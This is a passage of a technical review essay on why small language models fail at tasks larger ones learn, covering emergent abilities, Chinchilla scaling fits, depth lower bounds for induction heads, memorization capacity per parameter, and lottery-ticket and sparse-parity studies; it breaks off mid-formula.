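# Why small models never learn some tasks that larger models master: the minimum-size subnetwork explanation and its rivals

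## What it means for a small model never to learn a task

Large neural networks learn some tasks that smaller networks of the same design fail to learn from the same data. Researchers disagree about why. If the small network is too small to represent the solution, only a larger one can learn the task. If the obstacle is the training method or the mix of training data, a small network might still learn the task once those are changed.

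A well-known case is GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI presented in 2020. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained eight versions of GPT-3, with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and tested them on arithmetic problems. Each prompt included some solved examples, and the models got no further training for the task. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) reports that on three-digit addition, every version below 6 billion parameters was right less than 1 percent of the time, the 13-billion version 8 percent and the 175-billion version 80 percent. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) assigns the 1 percent to a model with six billion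 parameters, but no version of GPT-3 had that size, and the nearest had 2.7 and 6.7 billion.

Newer models have long since replaced GPT-3, and its arithmetic scores also depend on the prompt. According to the results table in *a survey on GPT-3* (2022), the 175-billion-parameter model got 34.2 percent of three-digit additions right without solved examples in the prompt and 80.4 percent with them. GPT-3's accuracy curve therefore reflects both how much arithmetic a model learned in training and how well it picks up a task from a prompt.

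In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models", and this has become the usual name for the pattern. A graph of performance against scale stays near chance up to some size, then rises well above it. In their examples, three-digit addition and subtraction emerge at 13 billion parameters, and the four- and five-digit versions at 175 billion. The definition doesn't explain what causes the rise. Wei and colleagues also warn that the size at which an ability appears is not fixed, since a smaller model may acquire it with better data. Krakauer and colleagues think this use of "emergence" is too broad, and would keep the word for cases where the network also forms new, more compact internal representations.

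### Size, training and what a network can compute

A network's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, mostly weights on the connections between its units. Depth is the number of layers of units, and width is the number of units or attention heads in a layer. An attention head is a component of the transformer, the architecture behind GPT-3, that brings information from other positions in the text to the position the network is working on. The smallest GPT-3 had 12 layers, with 768 units and 12 heads in each. The 13-billion-parameter version had 40 layers, with 5,140 units and 40 heads in each, and the largest had 96 layers, with 12,288 units and 96 heads in each. Depth and width grew together, so we cannot tell from the arithmetic results which of them mattered.

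Training starts from random weights. Gradient descent then takes a batch of examples, works out how the error on that batch would change with each weight, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. It repeats this many thousands of times. A number called the seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. Of two runs that differ only in their seed, one can learn the task while the other doesn't, so "the size at which the task is learned" is ambiguous. The size floor is the smallest model size at which any run learns the task. The observed threshold is the size at which a typical run starts to succeed, and it may be well above the floor.

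A subnetwork is a subset of a network's units and connections, considered as a network of its own. A circuit is a subnetwork that researchers have shown to carry out an identifiable computation in a trained model. For a given architecture, task and level of accuracy, some subnetwork must be the smallest that can perform the task at that level.

Whether such a subnetwork fits is a question of expressivity, which is what a network can compute under some setting of its weights, whether or not training finds that setting. Wei and colleagues mention one possible limit on expressivity, that a problem with many sequential steps might need more layers as the number of steps grows. Learnability is what a network learns to compute when a given method trains it on given data, so a network can be expressive enough for a task and still not learn it.

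Arithmetic is one example. *Evaluating Transformer Language Models on Arithmetic Operations Using Number Decomposition* (2023) describes a version of GPT-2, GPT-3's much smaller predecessor, that received extra training on numbers split into their digits. It did well on four- and five-digit addition and subtraction problems where GPT-3 did poorly, though the result does not cover multiplication. A network of that size can evidently hold a procedure for adding, regardless of what it learned from general text. Splitting the numbers in GPT-3's prompts in the same way, without changing its weights, made its results worse.

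### Two senses of "never"

"The small model never learns the task" can mean that the model is undertrained and would catch up with more data. It can also mean that the model would stay behind even with unlimited data from the same source.

A smaller model can sometimes catch up with a larger one by training on more data. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) compared Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, with Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training each model took about the same amount of computation. On MMLU, a test of 57 academic and professional subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent and Gopher 60.0 percent. Gopher's score therefore didn't require a model of its size, although it had seemed to.

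"Undertrained" has a different meaning in that literature. Hoffmann and colleagues apply the word to models that are too large for the amount of text they saw, given a fixed computing budget. The rule of thumb drawn from their work is 20 tokens per parameter, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-3 and Gopher had only one or two. But that ratio is best only for a fixed budget, and a small model can keep improving far beyond it. All the GPT-3 versions trained on about 300 billion tokens, which is 2,400 tokens per parameter for the smallest version and fewer than two for the largest. So the small versions failed at addition despite seeing plenty of text for their size. The experiment doesn't show whether ten or a hundred times more text would have helped.

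Failure at every size so far is also weak evidence of a permanent limit. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of word meaning, when given one example, and Brown and colleagues suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. Wei and colleagues point out that PaLM, a later model of the same general type, beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the architectural change Brown and colleagues had proposed.

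### The argument from scaling laws

No one can train a model on unlimited data, so the claim that a small model would stay behind has to rest on extrapolation. The usual tool is a scaling law, a formula fitted to many training runs:

$L(N,D) = L_0 + A/N^{\alpha} + B/D^{\beta}$

Here $L$ is the pretraining loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token of general text. $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $L_0$ is the error that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. With unlimited data the last term vanishes, but $A/N^{\alpha}$ shrinks only if the model grows.

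*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) bases two definitions on this remainder. $L_C(N)$ is the loss of a model of size $N$ under compute-optimal training, which uses the best split of a fixed budget between parameters and tokens. $L_\infty(N)$ is the model's loss with unlimited data. The definitions compare a small model of size $N_s$ with a large one of size $N_l$.

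- The large model's advantage is *learnable via data scaling* if the small model is behind under compute-optimal training but would overtake with unlimited data: $L_C(N_s) > L_C(N_l)$ and $L_\infty(N_s) < L_C(N_l)$.
- It is *learnable via model scaling* if the small model stays behind by more than some small margin $\epsilon$ even with unlimited data: $L_\infty(N_s) - L_C(N_l) > \epsilon$.

Under the published Chinchilla fit, a model with 100 million parameters never catches up with a 10-billion-parameter model trained on 200 billion tokens, even with unlimited text. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and found $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. One of their methods recommends 205 billion tokens for the larger model, close to the 200 billion used here. With unlimited data, the smaller model ends 0.77 above the irreducible loss (406.4 divided by $(10^8)^{0.34}$).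 The larger model ends 0.44 above it, with 0.16 from the model-size term and 0.28 from the data term.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published graph and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early and that rounding had distorted the printed values. Their estimates are $A = 482.01$, $B = 2085.43$, $\alpha = 0.3478$ and $\beta = 0.3658$. The table gives the loss above the irreducible level under both fits and adds a model with 1 billion parameters.

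| Model and training data | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million parameters, unlimited data | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| 1 billion parameters, unlimited data | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| 10 billion parameters, 200 billion tokens | 0.44 | 0.31 |

The 100-million-parameter model does worse than the large one under both fits. The 1-billion-parameter model overtakes the large one under the original fit but falls just short under the corrected one. So the existence of a gap is fairly robust to the choice of fit, but the size below which more data is no longer enough and a larger model is needed depends on which fit is used.

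Huang and colleagues also misstate the exponents in the Chinchilla loss formula. They give $\alpha \approx 0.46$ and $\beta \approx 0.51$, but in Hoffmann and colleagues these numbers describe how the best model size and the best number of tokens grow with the computing budget. The error affects one step of the argument, where Huang and colleagues reason that loss falls faster with size under unlimited data (exponent 0.46) than under compute-optimal training (exponent 0.34). With the correct values, the two exponents are equal.

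Their conclusion still holds. Training compute is roughly proportional to $N$ times $D$. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows step by step that minimising the loss at fixed compute gives $\alpha A/N^{\alpha} = \beta B/D^{\beta}$. The compute-optimal loss above $L_0$ is then $(1 + \alpha/\beta)$ times $A/N^{\alpha}$, which is what the same model would reach with unlimited data. Because this factor is constant, a large enough increase in $N$ makes up for it. With the original fit, a compute-optimal model reaches a lower loss than any model less than about a tenth of its size could reach with unlimited data. With the corrected fit, the threshold is about a seventh.

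### What the argument leaves open

This argument assumes that the power law holds far outside the range where anyone has checked it. Hoffmann and colleagues used 5 to 500 billion tokens and already saw some curvature in the relation between compute budget and best model size. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula, fitted to runs that used less compute, predicted the loss of larger runs less accurately as the gap in compute widened, up to a factor of 50. Extrapolating to unlimited data goes further still. Huang and colleagues concede in a footnote that power laws need not hold in the limit, and they use the argument as motivation for their experiments, not as proof.

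Even a correct formula would not explain why the small model remains worse than the larger one. Hoffmann and colleagues interpret $A/N^{\alpha}$ as the shortfall of a perfectly trained transformer of size $N$, which would make it a limit of expressivity. But they estimated the term from networks trained by gradient descent. If gradient descent regularly gets stuck in small networks, and more data does not help, the term also includes the resulting shortfall.

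A gap in average loss also doesn't show which task is missing. The difference of 0.33 between the two models in the worked example could come from slightly worse predictions on almost every token, with no task missing. A complete failure at one task, however, may barely change the average. Suppose a model spreads its predictions evenly over the ten digits wherever the text contains the answer to a sum. This adds about 2.3 to its loss on each digit (the natural logarithm of 10). If such digits make up one token in 100,000, the average rises by 0.000023. Ganguli and colleagues argue that performance on one task can jump as models grow while the average loss changes smoothly, because any one task is a tiny part of what a model predicts. To find out what a small model lacks, researchers have to test tasks one at a time.

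Four explanations compete for the results of such tests:

- The smallest subnetwork that can do the task is too large to fit in the small model.
- A solution would fit, but gradient descent fails to find it from the small model's starting weights.
- Common tasks take up the small model's limited units, and the weight updates they cause undo what it had learned about rare tasks, as Huang and colleagues argue.
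- The threshold comes from a metric that hides gradual progress, or from small models that trained too little.

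## The view that the smallest working subnetwork does not fit in a small model

The proposal is that small models fail at tasks such as GPT-3's three-digit addition because they have no room for a solution. No amount of training can overcome a lack of room, but that is true of any task, so it explains little unless these models do in fact lack the room.

The minimum-size subnetwork is the smallest subnetwork that can do a task at a chosen accuracy, such as answering 95 percent of test questions correctly. According to the proposal, a model too small to contain it cannot reach that accuracy with any seed, dataset or length of training.

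Whether a model can hold a subnetwork depends on more than its parameter count. The subnetwork may need a certain number of layers, of heads in a layer or of bits in each weight, and a surplus of one does not always make up for a shortage of another. A wide one-layer network can have more parameters than a narrow two-layer network and still be unable to hold a subnetwork that needs two layers.

The proposal makes three predictions for models below the size floor:

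- All seeds fail. A mixture of successes and failures at one size means that the size is above the floor.
- More data doesn't help, and neither does better data or a better training method, because these only affect which weights training arrives at.
- Weights that someone sets by hand fail too.

A single network that performs the task refutes the claim that models of its size are too small, whether it was trained from a lucky seed or built by hand, as some very small adders have been. Failed training runs are much weaker evidence for the claim, since a thousand of them can all miss a solution that exists. Proving that a model is too small requires showing that no setting of its weights works. Researchers have done this for some tasks that need several steps, and for storing facts they can compare the number of bits required with the number the weights can hold.

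### Why an induction head needs two layers

The best-understood case is the induction head, a circuit that continues repeated text. If "Mrs Dursley" has occurred in a passage and the current token is "Mrs" again, the circuit makes "Dursley" more likely as the next token. In general, it finds the earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how two attention heads in successive layers do this:

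1. The head in the first layer copies information about each token into the position after it. The position of "Dursley" now also contains the information that "Mrs" came before.
2. The head in the second layer, working at the second "Mrs", looks for a position that "Mrs" preceded. It finds "Dursley" and copies it into the prediction.

A standard transformer with one layer can't carry out this procedure. An attention head weights earlier positions by comparing a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each earlier one. In the first layer, the key for "Dursley" depends only on that token and its place in the text, so it contains no information about the "Mrs" before it.

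Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. They measured how well each model used its context by the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a passage. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose abruptly from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms), somewhere between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. The size of these models made little difference to the level reached. Induction heads formed in them during the same period. One-layer models never formed induction heads, and their difference in loss remained small.

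They also changed the architecture so that each head could blend a token's key with the key of the token before it, in a proportion learned during training. This adds one parameter per head. One-layer models with this change did learn to use their context. The ordinary one-layer models lacked a route for a particular piece of information, so the two-layer minimum comes from the standard transformer architecture, not from the task.

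### The proof for one layer

The training runs don't settle whether some unusual setting of the weights would let one layer solve the task. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that one layer can't unless it grows with the length of the input. A one-layer transformer that solves the task must have $hmp = \Omega(n)$, where $h$ is the number of heads, $m$ the number of dimensions each head works with, $p$ the bits of precision and $n$ the length of the input, so the product $hmp$ must grow at least in proportion to $n$. With two layers, the number of heads and dimensions can stay fixed, and only the precision has to grow, in proportion to the logarithm of $n$. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) also presents an explicit multi-layer construction.

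The proof converts a one-layer transformer into a way of sending messages.

1. Alice has a list of $k$ bits, and Bob has the number of one entry. Alice sends one message, and Bob must then name the bit at that entry. She doesn't know which entry he has, so she needs at least $k$ bits. With fewer, two different lists would lead to the same message, and Bob couldn't tell them apart at an entry where they differ.
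2. Together they write a sequence of $n = 2k + 1$ tokens. Alice's bits go in every second place. Bob puts a 0 in front of each bit except the one he wants, which gets a question mark. The final token is another question mark. The correct continuation is whatever followed the earlier question mark, and that is Bob's bit.
3. At the final position, each head computes a weighted average over all the tokens. The weight of a token depends on the token, its place and the final question mark, which both people know. Alice can therefore condense all her tokens into their own weighted average ($m$ numbers) and their total weight (one number).
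4. She does this for every head and sends about $C \cdot hmp$ bits, where $C$ is a constant. Bob adds his own tokens, finishes the computation and reads off the answer. Since no message under $k$ bits can work, $C \cdot hmp$ must be at least $k$, or about half the length of the sequence.

The passages in Olsson and colleagues' experiments were 512 tokens long, which would give Alice about 255 bits. Even with $C = 1$, the bound doesn't rule out one head with 16 dimensions and 16-bit numbers, because $1 \times 16 \times 16 = 256$. A realistic vocabulary makes the bound stricter, because each of Alice's tokens can carry more than one bit. With 50,000 possible tokens, each could carry nearly 16 bits, or about 4,000 in total. But a single layer of the smallest GPT-3, with 12 heads of 64 dimensions at 16 bits, has a product of 12,288. The theorem therefore establishes that a minimum size exists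 and rises with the length of the text, but we still depend on the training runs and the account of the mechanism to explain why one-layer models failed on passages this short.

The method is also hard to extend. *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (2024) shows that for any division of the input between Alice and Bob, some two-layer transformer can tell whether their halves are identical. A message scheme that covered all two-layer transformers would therefore need messages almost as long as the input, too long to give a useful bound. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) adds that bounds of this kind never prove that a given number of heads is too few at every dimension and precision. It does cite a result of that stronger type, for a task that two narrow heads can solve but one head of any width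 can't.

### Composing functions in a single pass

Depth also matters when a model has to look up one fact to know which other fact to look up. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, use the example of the birthday of Frédéric Chopin's father. The prompt gives the father's name in one sentence and the birthday for that name in another, so the model has to compose two functions, father-of and birthday-of.

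They prove that one attention layer can't do this reliably when $H(d+1)p < n \log_2 n$, where $H$ is the number of heads, $d$ the dimension of each head's output, $p$ the precision and $n$ the number of people. The argument resembles the one about Alice and Bob. Someone who knows only the birthdays has to condense them without knowing which father's birthday the question will require. If there are as many dates as people, there are $n^n$ possible assignments of birthdays, and identifying one takes $n \log_2 n$ bits.

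Unlike the induction bound, this one has no unknown constant. For a single layer like one in the smallest GPT-3, the left side is $12 \times 65 \times 16 = 12{,}480$ bits, so the bound takes effect at a little over 1,200 people. With 2,000 people, the right side is about 21,900 bits, and by the theorem the error rate is at least 14 percent, averaged over all possible functions and questions. This restricts what one layer can do, though a prompt with 2,000 fathers and 2,000 birthdays is unusual.

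Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, were the first to prove a limit of this type for several layers without relying on unproven conjectures. Their task is to evaluate a chain of $L$ functions, each of which takes the previous result and a new piece of the question. A GPT-type transformer with $L$ layers can't do this if $Hdp \le n^{2^{-4L}}$, where $n$ is now the length of the prompt in tokens. With one more layer, the task becomes easy, and the number of parameters needed grows only as a power of $\log n$.

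In theory this is a sharp dependence on depth, but the numbers are far from those of any actual model. For two layers the exponent is 1/256. A million raised to that power is about 1.06, so the theorem excludes practically no two-layer network at a prompt length of a million tokens. Excluding one with a product of 12,288 would require a prompt of about $10^{1047}$ tokens. The true minimum could be much higher than the proven one, but the theorem doesn't establish whether it is.

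These limits apply to a single forward pass, the computation that produces one token. A model that is allowed to write out intermediate steps can write "Nicolas Chopin" first and then use that name to look up his birthday. Chen and colleagues show that with this method, called chain of thought, one layer can evaluate the whole chain with few parameters. Peng and colleagues prove that a single layer needs to write far more tokens to compose many functions than to compose two. The minimum model size for a task can therefore be smaller when the model writes out steps than when it answers immediately, so researchers who test the effect of size have to state which kind of answer they allow.

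### How many facts a parameter can hold

To memorize facts, a network needs weights that can hold at least as many bits as the answers contain. Suppose it must be able to learn any table of $N$ questions, each with one of $T$ equally likely answers. There are $T^N$ such tables, and the network needs a different setting of its weights for each, so its weights must contain at least $N \log_2 T$ bits. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) use a more general version of this bound in *Physics of Language Models* and explain that it requires random data, because a designer who knew the table in advance could build it into the architecture and use no trainable parameters.

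Allen-Zhu and Li measured how many bits a trained network stores. They generated biographies of up to 20 million imaginary people, with details such as birth dates, universities and employers. Each biography held about 47.6 bits of information apart from the name. They then trained GPT-2-type models, mostly with between 1 million and 500 million parameters, on these biographies. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, storage peaked at about 2 bits per parameter, and no model stored more than 2.3. Depth and width hardly mattered. With 100 exposures to each fact, the peak fell to about 1 bit per parameter.

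Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on strings of random tokens, which a model can only memorise. They increased the amount of data until the total a model stored stopped rising, and estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. Capacity averaged 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit weights and 3.83 with 32-bit weights, so doubling the precision added very little. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two studies into a range of 2 to 4 bits. But Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured only 0.785 bits per parameter in small two-layer transformers that learned random labels. The figure evidently depends on the architecture, the kind of data and the training, so the range of 2 to 4 bits doesn't apply to every model.

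Suppose 10,000 questions each have 100 possible answers, and the correct answers are assigned at random. Each answer contains $\log_2 100 \approx 6.64$ bits, so the whole table contains about 66,400 bits. The number of parameters needed to store it depends on how many bits per parameter we assume.

| Storage rate | Bits per parameter | Parameters for the table |
|---|---|---|
| Song and Ye, random labels | 0.785 | about 84,600 |
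| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 exposures | 1 | about 66,400 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 exposures | 2 | about 33,200 |
| Morris and colleagues, random strings | 3.6 | about 18,500 |
| Every bit of a 16-bit weight | 16 | about 4,150 |

Only the last row follows from the counting argument. The other rows describe what gradient descent achieved, so they concern learnability rather than expressivity. A model with 10,000 parameters would probably fail to learn the table, but we can't infer from these rates that the table wouldn't fit. Training time also matters, since Allen-Zhu and Li measured twice the capacity with ten times as many exposures.

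Counting answers doesn't give a minimum network size if a rule generates them, because the network doesn't have to be able to learn every possible table. Suppose the 10,000 questions are all the ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, and the answer is the last two digits of their sum. A single sentence specifies this table, and a network that carries out the rule may need far fewer parameters than one that stores 10,000 answers.

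It is less clear how many parameters a rule saves in practice. Song and Ye trained transformers on half of all division problems in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around at a prime $p$ as hours do on a clock. For $p = 113$, memorizing the training answers as if they were random would take about 43,300 bits, or about 55,000 parameters at 0.785 bits per parameter. The smallest models that got both halves right had only slightly fewer parameters than that. Storing the answers to both halves would take about 110,000 parameters, so these models were smaller by a little more than a factor of two, much less than such a short rule would suggest. Either division needs many parameters in this architecture, or the training method missed smaller solutions.

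### Solutions that only larger networks can formulate

*The Semantic Landscape Paradigm for Neural Networks* (Gokhale, 2023) turns the proposal into a general model of learning. It represents every algorithm a network could carry out as a point on a graph. Each point has a "fallibility", which measures how far the algorithm's answers are from the truth over all possible inputs. Training moves the network from point to point along the graph's links, and the network improves when it reaches a point with lower fallibility.

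In this picture, more data adds links, while more parameters add points because a larger network can represent algorithms that a smaller one can't. Even infinite data can't add links to a missing point. Gokhale describes a network with too little data as "unable to find paths" to good solutions and one with too few parameters as "unable to formulate" them.

Gokhale's model could also explain sudden improvement. In physics, percolation is the abrupt appearance of a connected path through a network as points or links are added one by one. Gokhale suggests that the same happens as models grow. Each new parameter makes a few more algorithms available, with little visible effect until one of them completes a path from poor solutions to good ones.

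This differs from the strict proposal in that the algorithm that completes the path may be only a stage on the way to the final solution. A small network could then have room for the final solution but not for that earlier stage. It would fail with every seed and any amount of data, as the strict proposal predicts, but would succeed if someone set its weights by hand. Only an experiment with hand-set weights could distinguish the two cases.

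Gokhale bases his model on a conjecture about how weights encode algorithms, and he did not test it on trained networks. The model explains why there might be a threshold, but it gives no way to calculate the size at which a particular solution becomes available. In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) found experimental support for a percolation model in transformers that learned an artificial language, but they varied the amount of training data. Their threshold is the point in training at which a model has seen enough combinations of words and properties, so it is not evidence for a minimum model size.

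### Why the known floors are so far below the observed thresholds

One objection to this view is that every minimum size anyone has proved or calculated is far smaller than the models that fail. An induction head needs two layers, and the smallest GPT-3 had twelve. It also had 125 million parameters, far more than it would need to store the answer to every three-digit addition problem. There are a million ordered pairs of whole numbers below 1,000, and each sum takes about 11 bits to store because there are fewer than 2,000 possible values. A table of all the sums would take 11 million bits, or 5.5 million parameters at 2 bits each, which is less than 5 percent of the model. The size of the task alone therefore doesn't explain why GPT-3's small versions failed at three-digit addition.

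Defenders of the proposal can reply that a language model also needs circuits for grammar, names, quotation and thousands of other things, and that the addition circuit has to fit in the capacity left over. On this view, a model learns a task that needs $s$ units of capacity only if $K - U \ge s$, where $K$ is the model's total capacity and $U$ is the capacity that other tasks occupy. The smallest model observed to learn addition can therefore be far larger than the addition circuit.

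The demand for capacity is large. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the smallest GPT-3 could store 450 million bits, or about 0.0015 bits for each of its 300 billion training tokens. Nearly any text contains more information than that, and there is always something else that would lower the loss slightly if the model could store it.

To test how unrelated material affects storage, Allen-Zhu and Li mixed their biographies with junk text, using seven tokens of junk for each useful one. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, the models stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. The loss shrank from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2 when the experimenters put a special token in front of every useful passage. Since the models were the same size and the junk was still there, most of the missing facts would have fitted all along, and the experiment supports the reply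 less strongly than the twentyfold loss suggests. Longer training also helped: after 1,000 exposures, the models trained with junk stored only 1.3 times less than models without junk had stored after 100. The junk mostly affected what the models stored in the available space and how quickly they stored it.

The reply also weakens the original proposal. If addition had a strict minimum size, no dataset would help a model below it. If the problem is instead that other tasks leave too little capacity, a small model should learn addition when it trains on nothing else, and it may learn it from general text that contains enough sums. Setting the weights by hand should also work, though the model would do worse on other tasks. The remaining claim is that more data *with the same mixture of tasks* doesn't help. The main issue is then how a model divides its capacity between common and rare tasks,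 and the size of the smallest subnetwork for one task explains only part of the threshold.

$U$ is also hard to calculate because circuits can share components. A set of tasks may therefore need much less capacity together than the sum of what each would need alone. Olsson and colleagues found that heads which copy literal repetitions also take part in more abstract pattern matching. Most of the circuit for a task that uses such matching may already be in place, so the task could need very little extra capacity. Without an independent measurement of $U$, defenders can explain any observed threshold by assuming that the other tasks took up the rest of the model.

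## The view that the solution fits but training misses it

A small model may have room for a solution that gradient descent doesn't find, since the known minimum sizes are far below the sizes at which models such as GPT-3 fail. Gradient descent moves in small steps, so it can get stuck in a local minimum, a setting of the weights where every small change makes the loss worse even though a far better setting exists.

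Wider networks get stuck less often, and two accounts try to explain why. According to the lottery ticket account, a wide network contains more small subnetworks, so at least one is more likely to start with favourable weights. According to the escape dimensions account, which Martinelli, Brea and Gerstner (2026) set out in *The Puzzling Success of Overparameterization*, the extra weights give gradient descent ways out of minima that would trap a narrower network.

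### Prune, reset and retrain

The lottery account comes from experiments on pruning, which means removing connections from a trained network. Researchers already knew that they could remove over 90 percent of the weights without harming accuracy, and that the small network left over trained poorly if it started again from new random weights. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found that it trains well if it gets its old starting weights back. Their procedure has four steps:

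1. Give a network random starting weights and record them.
2. Train the network.
3. Remove the connections whose weights ended up closest to zero.
4. Reset the remaining weights to their recorded starting values and train again.

They usually repeated this many times, removing about a fifth of the remaining weights each round, which leaves roughly 3.5 percent after 15 rounds. A subnetwork with its original starting weights is a winning ticket if, when trained alone, it can match the full network's accuracy in no more training steps.

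Frankle and Carbin trained a network with 266,000 weights to recognise handwritten digits. A ticket, meaning a pruned version of the network reset to its original starting weights, reached its lowest validation loss 38 percent sooner than the full network when it kept 21 percent of the weights. A ticket with 3.6 percent, or about 9,600 weights, did about as well as the full network. When Frankle and Carbin gave the 21 percent ticket new random starting weights, it needed 2.5 times as many steps and ended half a percentage point less accurate. The ticket's original starting weights were not already close to a solution, since they moved further during training than the weights that pruning removed.

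Starting values mattered most in networks with few spare weights. In VGG-19, an image classifier with 20 million weights, the subnetworks left after pruning up to 80 percent of the weights trained well even from new random values. After heavier pruning, subnetworks trained well only from their original starting values.

These results are only indirect evidence about tasks that small models never learn. In the digit experiment, every network that kept at least 5 percent of its weights reached 100 percent accuracy on the training data, including those with new starting weights. The networks with new starting weights learned more slowly and were slightly less accurate on new images. A pruned network also differs from an ordinary small model, because researchers select its sparse pattern of connections by first training a large network. An ordinary narrow network with 9,600 weights may be unable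 to represent the same solution.

### The hypothesis and the conjecture

Frankle and Carbin made two claims that later writers often confuse. Their hypothesis is that a large network with random weights contains a subnetwork that could match it when trained alone from the same starting weights. Their experiments support this for image classifiers, and Martinelli and colleagues accept it as well established. Their conjecture is that gradient descent "seeks out and trains" such a subnetwork, and that large networks are easier to train because they contain more candidates. They called this conjecture untested, and evidence for the hypothesis doesn't establish it, because a large network could contain such a subnetwork but train successfully for another reason.

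The conjecture is appealing because repeated chances add up quickly. If each of $n$ independent attempts succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

$1 - (1 - p)^n$

With $p = 0.05$, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 64 percent for 20 attempts and 97 percent for 70. The formula is exact for separate training runs with different seeds, but not for subnetworks of a single network, which share units and so are not independent attempts.

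*Tilting the Odds at the Lottery* (Mannelli, Ivashynka and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a network has to separate two classes of points that lie in four clusters, one in each quadrant of a plane. Four hidden units are enough for the best solution, but training can miss it if the units' starting weights leave a quadrant uncovered. If each unit starts in a random quadrant, four units cover all four quadrants 9 percent of the time, and ten units do so 78 percent of the time.

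Ten units contain 210 different groups of four. If each group independently had a 9 percent chance of succeeding, the chance that all of them fail would be about one in a billion. The actual chance is 22 percent, because an empty quadrant makes every group fail at once. Extra width helps for the reason given in the lottery account, but counting subnetworks as if they were independent greatly exaggerates the benefit.

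The same problem affects the debate over whether lottery tickets imply that networks will keep improving as they grow. Kokotajlo raised the question in a 2020 forum post. Martinelli and colleagues quote the post as an example of the lottery account and add that he later expressed doubts about that reading. The answer depends partly on how much tickets differ in quality. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of a thousand independent tickets is on average 3.2 standard deviations above the mean and the best of a million is 4.9 above, so a thousand times as many tickets brings only a modest gain. But if a few rare tickets are vastly better than the rest, larger networks would keep finding better ones.

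One reply is that gains could continue even if subnetwork quality follows a bell curve, because the number of subnetworks grows exponentially with the number of connections. Doubling the connections roughly squares the number of subnetworks, which would raise the best subnetwork's lead over the average by a factor of about 1.4. But this estimate again treats overlapping subnetworks as independent.

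### Sparse parity and the value of width

The best evidence for the lottery account comes from a puzzle called sparse parity. A lamp has $n$ switches, of which only $k$ work. Flipping any working switch turns the lamp on or off. A network is trained on examples of switch positions and the lamp's state, and has to learn to predict the state from the positions.

If three switches work, someone who knows only two of them still predicts no better than a coin toss, because the third is equally likely to be up or down. With 50 switches, there are 19,600 possible sets of three. A few dozen examples are enough in principle to identify the right set, but a learner that gets no feedback on partly correct guesses may need an enormous amount of computation to find it.

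In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Barak, Edelman and colleagues trained many kinds of network on this task with a continuous supply of new examples. Some had only $k$ hidden units, the fewest that can represent the solution in that architecture. These networks reached 100 percent accuracy in at least five of 25 runs at the best learning rate, when there were at most 30 switches, of which two to four worked, and each batch had at least 16 examples. So networks of the minimum size can learn the task, though not necessarily in every run.

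Another test was whether training amounts to random guessing. A random search would sometimes succeed in its first few steps, but none of a million training runs succeeded near the start. Runs that shared starting weights but saw different examples took similar amounts of time. Chance therefore affects training time mainly through the starting weights. After that, training makes steady progress that doesn't show in the error rate until late.

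Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, then studied training with a fixed number of examples. They did about 200,000 training runs, with 10 to 100,000 hidden units and 100 to a million examples. Wider networks succeeded more often, with fewer examples and in fewer steps. Narrow networks could also succeed, but they needed more data. At some widths, however, more data lowered the success rate. This effect disappeared in wider networks.

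Edelman and colleagues explain the benefit of width as a parallel search for neurons that happen to start with favorable connections. In one version of their theory, each neuron starts with connections to $s$ switches chosen at random. The chance that these include all $k$ working switches is roughly $(s/n)^k$. When they do, training only has to distinguish the working switches from the neuron's other switches, so the number of examples needed falls by a factor of about $(n/s)^{k-1}$.

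Suppose there are 1,000 switches, four of them work, and each neuron starts connected to 100 of them. Only about one neuron in 10,000 is connected to all four working switches, so the network has to be very wide to contain one. But it needs only about a thousandth as much data as a network whose neurons start connected to every switch.

They also prove a limit on what gradient descent can achieve when each gradient contains a certain amount of noise. For some choice of working switches, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the chance that training picks up any information about them is at most about

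$2rTm / \binom{n}{k}$

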